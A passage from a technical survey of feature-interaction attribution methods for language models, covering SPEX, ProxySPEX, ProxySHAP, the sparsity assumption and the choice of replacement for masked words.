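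The bank model is not hierarchical in this sense, since ABU has a coefficient of −1/2 and every pair has a coefficient of zero. Trees can still learn it, because A alone predicts the output better than chance and splitting on A reveals the roles of B and U. When a function is made only of large products, no single feature predicts the output better than chance. The trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random products of five features each.

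For the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries. Total time fell only by factors of about three and five, probably because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, which scores each feature separately. For a 300-word prompt, the tests used between about 4,900 and 19,700 queries.

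SPEX competed with Lasso in these tests only at the larger numbers of queries. Kang and colleagues had found it more efficient, as it often beat linear methods even at b = 4. The size of the models tested is also unclear, because the question-answering tasks used Llama models with 8 billion parameters according to the main text, but one with 3 billion according to the appendix.

### Many scores from one recovered function

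SPEX and ProxySPEX separate the querying from the choice of score. Once they have recovered the coefficients, a user can compute several attributions without running the language model again. For example:

Shapley value of feature i = 2 × Σ c(T)/|T|, over sets T that contain i and have an odd number of features

Banzhaf value of feature i = 2 × c({i})

In the bank model, A has a Shapley value of 2 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 2/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1. If outputs are coded 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, these values halve to 1/3 and 1/2. The 1/3 is the value that SHAP gives with an all-false baseline.

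The scores can differ for the same interaction. When U is hidden, a yes requires both A and B, so their interaction is +2. When U is visible, either one is enough, so their interaction is −2. The Möbius score hides all other features and gives +2, while the Banzhaf interaction score averages over both cases and gives 0.

This choice also mattered in practice when *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used SPEX to choose interactions for simpler models of tabular data. With six interactions, the resulting models' average rank among nine methods ranged from 3.5 to 6.1, depending on the score.

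Any error in the recovered function carries over to every score. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which corrects for this error by using the recorded outputs to estimate what the trees missed. With this correction, the scores become exact once the user has queried all 2ⁿ masks. ProxySHAP also computes the scores directly from the trees, which is much faster than first extracting Fourier coefficients. Thies and colleagues report lower errors than with ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

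The guarantee is of little use for long prompts. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries far exceeds nᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of up to k among n features. For interactions of up to three words in a 300-word prompt, that means far more than 90,000 queries. With 60 to 72 features in an image-and-text model, the correction did not improve the explanations and took about ten times as long.

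Users who want only Shapley values can limit the search to sets with an odd number of features, because the Shapley formula does not use even-sized sets. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to choose odd-sized sets and then fits their coefficients by regression. *ShapleyOG* (2026) builds the same restriction into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and chooses its queries adaptively.

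### Evidence that few interactions matter

SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions have large effects, rather than on a general guarantee. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when this assumption does not hold.

Several studies support the sparsity assumption. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reproduced language models' outputs on all masked inputs with very little error, using only the largest 3% to 5% of interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found similar sparsity across models and datasets, based on 20 inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also found sparsity, using 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. It lists conditions that lead to sparsity, such as the average output falling steadily as the mask hides more features.

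That last study measured AND-OR interactions, which differ from SPEX's products. The condition "all 20 of these words are visible" is a single AND term, but it has over a million equally large Fourier coefficients. The study's evidence therefore supports SPEX only if the important interactions involve few features. Checking all masks is also feasible only for a small number of features, so such checks are weaker evidence about prompts with hundreds of words.

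SPEX found an average of 370 terms in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest. Faithfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range, so the lower count doesn't show that the model processes long reviews more simply. SPEX may have missed many small terms or a few large ones in the longer reviews.

A user can test an explanation without assuming sparsity by measuring its faithfulness on new random masks. Drawing them uniformly requires no solver because every mask is allowed. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 masks per prompt, which would add about a fifth to a budget of 4,900 queries.

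### Constraints on masked text

Most masked prompts are not text that anyone would write. CLIME uses a Boolean formula to exclude impossible clients, but no short formula describes fluent language. Deleting "never" from the example sentence leaves good English with the opposite meaning, while deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress". A formula can keep a phrase together or require at least half of the words to remain, but neither rule ensures that the result makes sense. Using whole sentences as features avoids many grammatical problems but makes the explanation coarser.

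Even a simple formula would conflict with SPEX's masks, because SPEX needs the output for every mask in its design. Only four of the 12 bank queries above describe possible clients, and those four are not enough to distinguish A from B.

ProxySPEX uses random masks, so a constrained sampler could supply them. But its conversion from trees to coefficients weights all masks equally, including those the sampler excludes. The trees could also use A or B interchangeably, as CLIME's weighted sum does.

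### What to put in place of a masked word

How hidden words are replaced can matter more than which words are hidden. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages from a model by replacing every token with the same average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). This reduced the probability of each answer token to about 18% of its previous value, whichever passage was hidden. With blank tokens instead, the probability stayed at about 97% of its previous value. The test with the average embedding therefore measured the damage from the replacement, not the importance of the passage. For audio and video, the two replacements gave similar results.

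Training affects which replacements for removed text a model can handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, so a mask already marks missing information. Models that generate one token at a time, such as Llama, normally have no trained equivalent, which makes SPEX's placeholder harder to justify for the question-answering tests.

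*Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to word embeddings instead of replacing words. This keeps inputs closer to the data the model was trained on, but it requires access to the embeddings, which a service that accepts only text does not provide.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, producing one version for each mask. It leaves the visible words unchanged, whereas an earlier method paraphrased freely and could change syntax, vocabulary and tone all at once. The text is more natural, but every query needs an extra language model run, and the result depends on the words that model chooses.

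Fluent replacements can also restore the hidden information, as conditional value functions do. A tool that filled gaps according to the bank's rules would recover A from B, so hiding A alone would never change the output, even if the model used only A.
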